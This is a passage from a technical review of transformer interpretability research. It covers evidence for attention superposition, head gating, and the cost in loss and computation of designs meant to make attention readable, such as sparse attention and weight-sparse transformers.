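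In *Progress on Attention* (a 2025 update from Anthropic), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 features to reproduce a layer of an 18-layer model. Each feature could move information along its own mixture of the layer's attention maps. In a second version, each feature had to use the map of a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

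The result suggests that the model uses several heads for some jobs. But a feature that can combine maps is also more flexible than one that can't, so it should do somewhat better anyway. That flexibility doesn't as easily explain why single-head features are harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues call this finding moderate evidence and ask readers to treat all their results as preliminary.

They also found signs that jobs extend across layers. A single set of features trained on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as separate sets for each layer. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so their heads may receive much the same information even if they use it for different purposes.

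### How strong is the evidence for superposition?

Jermyn and colleagues became more confident in attention superposition, both across heads and across layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, still suspect that it exists but say there is no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a job that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The "you" unit doesn't meet this standard because, although it is spread almost evenly over two heads in layer 5, both are recognisable induction heads.

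The replacement models may also create some of the spreading that researchers measure with them. Each of He and colleagues' units writes in only one direction, so a head that copies many kinds of words appears as many units. Luger and colleagues think such a head might be better understood as doing a single job. Most of the units never become active, and groups of 64 or 128 units share one QK circuit, so the units aren't fully independent.

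Singh and colleagues found a hint of superposition in their small two-layer model, which has eight heads of dimension 8 in the second layer and 12,800 characters to label. The eight heads' attention maps looked the same when averaged over many sequences but often differed on single sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improved its performance when it worked alone, but often made the model worse when all eight heads were active. The heads therefore seem to depend on one another's imperfect attention, though Singh and colleagues describe this as speculative.

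Heads in larger models also have roles that depend on one another. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in four Llama 3 models a gate between 0 and 1. They adjusted the gates to improve performance on a task, once with a slight push towards open gates and once with a slight push towards closed ones. A head helps if its gate stays open despite the push to close, and interferes if its gate stays closed despite the push to open.

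Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times for each task. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, but few did so in all ten. On grammar questions, around 70% of heads helped in at least one run, and at most 1.5% helped in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% helped in all ten, depending on the model. They conclude that a model contains several overlapping circuits that can each do the task.

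This makes it risky to state a head's job without saying which other heads are active, but it isn't direct evidence for superposition. If either of two heads can do a job alone, one run may keep the first and another run the second, even though the job was never divided between them.

### Would more heads separate the jobs?

If jobs share heads only because there are too few heads, adding heads should let each job have its own. Jermyn and colleagues tried something close to this by training a layer with many heads to imitate a layer of an existing model, with a penalty that favoured simple heads. Some of the new heads followed a single skip-trigram, and others appeared to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers think their training method probably caused this and that the approach could still work.

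He and colleagues got clearer results with 500 to 1,000 times the original number of heads. But they also allowed only a few units to be active at a time, so the extra heads may not be what made the units readable. Both experiments also imitate a finished model, so they don't show whether a model trained with more heads from the start would give each one a single job. Kerce and Fox's models developed more distinct maps as they gained heads, but a head with a distinct map can still have several jobs.

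At a fixed model width, adding heads makes each one narrower, which may make the jobs harder to separate. He and colleagues found that their units reproduced the original layer much less well when their queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some single jobs need many dimensions. A narrow head might then do only part of a job, and splitting heads further would spread jobs across more heads instead of separating them. However, a model trained with narrow heads might find other ways to do the same work.

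There can also be far too many jobs for each to have its own head. Singh and colleagues' model has to link 12,800 characters to their labels with eight heads in its second layer, or 1,600 links per head if split equally. Even dividing its width of 64 into 64 heads of dimension 1, the most possible, would leave 200 links per head.

Even a complete list of a head's jobs wouldn't explain why it attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues' features reuse the original model's attention maps, so they show what information moves between tokens but not how the model produces the maps. When the researchers tried to rebuild the maps from simple pairs of query and key features, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many other features they added. They could not reproduce the original maps accurately with a reasonable number of active features, and they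 suspect that such simple pairs may not be enough.

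## What does readability cost in capacity?

Depending on the design, making a transformer more readable can have effects ranging from a slightly higher loss to a thousandfold increase in computation. Using fewer layers doesn't hurt performance on some tasks, but it makes others impossible. Of the methods tested on a large model, the one with the smallest penalty keeps the same number of layers and heads and trains the model to use far fewer attention weights.

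A design meant to make attention maps readable can reduce accuracy, require more computation, or both. Some researchers measured readability, while others assumed that a shallower or sparser model would be readable.

### Can layers replace heads?

A layer with eight heads produces eight attention maps, and so do eight layers with one head each. Liu, Liu and Han (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*, compared the two arrangements by rebuilding three standard models so that every head had its own layer. They also divided the feed-forward blocks among the new layers, so the total number of weights stayed almost the same, and they kept the head dimension at 64.

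| Model and test | Original | Score | Rebuilt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model (BLEU) | 6 + 6 layers of 8 heads | 27.9 | 48 + 48 layers of 1 head | 28.4 |
| BERT-base (% correct on MNLI) | 12 layers of 12 heads | 84.4 | 144 layers of 1 head | 85.6 |
| BERT-large (% correct on MNLI) | 24 layers of 16 heads | 86.3 | 384 layers of 1 head | 87.7 |

MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The deep versions scored higher on all three tests, and the gain grew as Liu and colleagues turned more heads into layers. They argue that a head can build on the results of heads in earlier layers, but not on those of heads in its own layer. But the rebuilt models also have many more feed-forward blocks in sequence, so the gain may not come from attention.

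The deep models were harder to train. Two of the three failed with the usual starting weights. The third, with 144 layers, trained with those weights but failed when the researchers changed how they set them. Admin, a method that adapts the starting weights to the model, fixed these failures. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of having several heads per layer is stable training, because the same number of heads then needs fewer layers. The 144-layer model did about equally well with and without Admin, so Admin doesn't explain the higher scores.

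Training the 48-layer translation model took about twice as long as training the original, though the two types of model ran at similar speeds once trained. The paper's introduction reports that a 36-layer single-head model learned faster than a six-layer model with six heads, but a later section reports that the original eight-head model learned faster than the 48-layer one. It is unclear whether deep single-head models generally need less training data.

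Liu and colleagues did not measure readability. The rebuilt BERT-base would still have 144 maps, but information could pass through as many as 144 heads in a row instead of 12. At each layer of the original, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass the layer, which gives 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion. The rebuilt model, with one head per layer, has 2¹⁴⁴ paths, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Replacing heads with layers therefore leaves the number of maps unchanged but makes it much harder to work out how they combine.

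### What shallow models can't do

Conversely, using more heads in fewer layers should make maps easier to read. In a model with one attention layer, a weight on "birds" applies to that word alone, and no head depends on an earlier one. Muşat noted in 2024 that researchers had worked out the mechanisms of one- and two-layer transformers, but that understanding deeper ones remained an open problem.

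A shallow model isn't automatically readable, though. The bracket-matching models that Wen and colleagues trained had only two layers, and their attention maps still varied widely. How much performance a shallow model gives up depends on the task. The models that predicted age from clinical measurements did as well with 3 layers as with 20.

Other tasks can't be done in one layer. In *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, Chen and Zou (2024) designed four tasks and studied how many attention layers each requires.

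| Task | What the model has to do | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Give each training sequence its own label | 1 is enough |
| Reasoning | Find the answer that follows a repeated question earlier in the text | At least 2 |
| Generalization | Recognise a pattern such as ABA whatever the symbols are | At least 2 |
| Contextual generalization | Find the answer that follows an earlier example of the same pattern | May need 3 |

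Like induction, the reasoning task needs a second layer because an earlier layer must first copy each question to its answer's position.

Chen and Zou proved these results for simplified transformers that have no feed-forward blocks and use a different function in place of the softmax. Each head has full-sized matrices, so adding heads doesn't make each one narrower. The exact layer counts may not apply to ordinary language models. The proofs address what a model can do and don't compare how readable its attention maps are at different depths.

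For memorization, by contrast, either heads or layers will do. Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2025), in *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers*, proved that a deep transformer with one head per layer can reproduce any finite set of input and output sequences, provided the inputs differ from one another and no sequence repeats a token. Their construction with softmax attention uses

L = 2M + 3N

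blocks, where N is the number of sequences and M is the total number of output tokens. A thousand sequences with one output token each would need 5,000 blocks, however long the inputs are. They cite an earlier result in which a single layer memorizes N sequences of length n with a number of heads proportional to N/n.

The deep construction uses attention to merge the tokens of each sequence until only the required outputs remain, while feed-forward layers keep different sequences apart. This merging is useful here, but it would leave little to read in the later maps. Alcalde and colleagues don't discuss readability, and their formula describes one way of building such a model, not the smallest possible one.

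### Separate streams and restricted heads

The Dual-Stream Transformer, by Kerce and Fox, keeps its depth but limits how information moves between parts of the model. It splits the residual stream into two:

x = x_t + x_e

The token stream, x_t, starts as the token's original vector, and only attention adds to it. The context stream, x_e, starts at zero, and only feed-forward blocks add to it. Heads compute their queries and keys from both streams but take their values from the token stream alone. A feed-forward block can therefore influence where a head attends, but the head can't copy the block's output.

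The design also limits how heads exchange information. In a standard transformer, every entry of one head's vector can affect every entry of another's. Kerce and Fox call this dense mixing and compare it with two stricter levels:

- With Kronecker mixing, each pair of heads shares a single number, which multiplies the whole vector passing between them.
- With independent mixing, heads exchange nothing, but each can transform its own vector freely.

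Suppose two heads hold the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the Kronecker weights for the first head are 0.5 and 2. The first head's new vector is 0.5 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (6.5, 9). For a layer of six heads, the weights for all exchanges between heads fit in a table of 36 numbers, which a person can inspect, whereas a dense matrix in the same model has 266,256 numbers.

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in feed-forward blocks | Validation loss | Increase |
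|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

Restricting the feed-forward blocks raises the loss more than restricting attention does. Kronecker mixing can rescale a head's vector but not rearrange its entries, so it can't express everything that independent mixing can, contrary to Kerce and Fox's claim. Its lower loss than independent mixing is therefore an experimental result that the definitions don't guarantee. The restricted models are also smaller, which may account for some of their higher loss. Kronecker mixing removes about 3.2 million weights from a model whose size the paper gives as 23 million in one place and 29 million in another.

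These percentages don't include the effect of splitting the stream, because the dense model in the first row already has two streams. In a separate comparison with Kronecker mixing throughout, the loss was 2.58 with one stream and 2.67 with two, an increase of 3.5%. If the two effects add up, the recommended design is about 6% worse than a standard transformer, rather than 2.5%. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons used different vocabularies and amounts of training.

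One version addresses the mixing problem by freezing the token stream, so that attention also writes to the context stream. Heads in every layer then copy from the original token vectors, so a weight on "birds" in the last layer refers to the word "birds". The loss was 2.66, about the same as without freezing. But a head can no longer pass on what an earlier head copied, which rules out composition through values. Composition through queries and keys is still possible, so the reason for a link can still be unclear from the map.

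Kerce and Fox measured readability, but neither of their tests compares the recommended design with the dense one, so they don't show how much readability the recommended design gains for the 2.5%. Their test of how distinct and concentrated maps are compared models with different numbers of heads, all with Kronecker mixing. Their comparison of heads that find earlier mentions of a person or thing used independent mixing.

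Multiplying the scores of trained models by 16 before the softmax sharpened their maps but raised the loss by 16%, to 2.14, with Kronecker mixing and by 20%, to 2.16, with dense mixing. Both models still produced usable text, so the result is only weak evidence for the restricted design. It shows that sharpening maps after training raises the loss considerably if the model can't adapt.

### Training a model to use fewer attention weights

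Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, let the model adapt. They started with trained language models and added a gate to every attention weight:

output = (G × softmax(QKᵀ / √d)) V

G has one entry, or gate, for each attention weight, and × here multiplies entry by entry. A gate is 1 with probability sigmoid(q · k) and 0 otherwise, where q and k are the query and key of the two tokens. If the gates for the row 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 are 1, 0, 0, 0, the row becomes 0.97, 0, 0, 0. The row no longer sums to 1, and if all its gates are 0, the head adds nothing at that position.

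Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the loss at a chosen target. The penalty on open gates grows when the loss is below the target and shrinks when it is above.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss (reached within 0.01) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Length of training texts (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
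| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

A GPT-2 map for 64 tokens keeps fewer than ten weights on average, so most of its rows are blank. The attention sink also mostly disappears. From the sixth layer on, almost no attention goes to the first token, presumably because a head can now attend to no tokens at all.

The loss rose by 0.6% in GPT-2 and 1.8% in OLMo-7B. These increases may understate how much sparsity hurts performance, because the dense models didn't get the same extra training. In a preliminary test on Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues gave the dense and sparse versions the same training, on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The losses were comparable, and both versions found about 92% of the items hidden in long texts.

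They measured readability mainly by circuit size. For each task, they ranked the heads by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer, then counted how many they needed to account for 90% of that preference. On one prompt that required copying a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed nine, which had cleaner induction patterns. On the other tasks, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention weights.

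The reduction in heads is better evidence than the reduction in attention weights. The sparse models keep only about 0.2% to 0.4% of their attention weights, so a circuit could hardly avoid using fewer of them. The number of available heads is unchanged, so a circuit that uses fewer heads suggests that the computation has become less spread out.

Draye and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80% of the link between the two words, compared with more than 40 in the original. Because most of the sparse model's weights are exactly zero, this kind of analysis took minutes instead of hours.

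Draye and colleagues trained two transformers to add two-digit numbers, an ordinary one and a sparse one with a penalty on its attention weights. Each had four layers with one head per layer. Both gave correct sums, but the ordinary model spread information across all positions. In the sparse model, the first layer attended to the digits to be added, and the second attended to the carry only when there was one. Since depth and head count were the same, the penalty caused this difference.

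However, the sparse model doesn't show more clearly how the original works. On two tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. Within individual heads, the largest weights in the two versions overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Someone who wants to understand a model already in use would therefore have to replace it with its sparse version.

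### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most of the model's learned weights, rather than its attention weights, to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix, which left about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. A neuron or head can then read only a few entries of the residual stream, so the model has less opportunity to mix unrelated functions.

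They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing every other part of the model with its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

One circuit uses only nine connections to close a string. An early feed-forward block detects quotation marks and records whether they are single or double. A head in a later layer then attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Deleting a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task, so these circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

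Another circuit shows that a readable model can have uninformative attention maps. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, a head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text. Its values mark the open brackets, so their average indicates how deeply the current list is nested. Because the map is diffuse, only the weights show what the head does.

Gao and colleagues used this account to predict a mistake. The same number of brackets produces a smaller average in a longer text, so the model should fail to close a nested list properly if the list is long enough. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behaviour on new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit alone.

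The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, all for tasks that looked simple. Each circuit took about a day. The circuits for harder tasks were not fully separated, and parts of them also had other functions. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of weights in dense models.

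The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full matrices. Gao and colleagues could not scale the models past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also lists unstable training as a main limitation.

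Making a model sparser at a fixed total size raised its loss and shrank its circuits. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights lowered its loss and also shrank its circuits. The number of layers stayed the same in the second comparison, so the improvement didn't come from depth.

Most of these models had 8 layers, a width of 2,048 and a head dimension of only 16, which gives 128 heads per layer if the heads divide the width evenly, as is usual. Gao and colleagues say that small heads seemed to do fewer unrelated jobs, but they describe this as anecdotal. The observation fits the idea that more heads help to separate jobs, but the narrow heads could also be easier to understand because the weights are sparse.

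They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned translations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

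### The costs side by side

The losses below come from different texts and vocabularies, so the percentages are only a rough guide to which design costs more.

| Design | Cost in loss or ability | Cost in computation | Measure of readability | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per layer, many layers | None; scores rose | Training about twice as slow | None | 337 million weights, 384 layers |
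| One attention layer | Fails at tasks that need several steps | Not compared | None; argued from the lack of composition | Theory and small experiments |
| Dual-Stream, Kronecker mixing | 2.5% higher loss, plus about 3.5% for splitting the stream | Not reported | Distinctness and entropy of maps, but not against the dense version | 23 or 29 million weights |
| Sparse attention added after training | 0.6% to 1.8% higher loss | 7 to 14 days on one GPU | Size of circuits, plus examples of maps | 7 billion weights |
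| Weight-sparse transformer | None when matched with a dense model of equal loss | 100 to 1,000 times as much | Size of circuits, plus three worked out by hand | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
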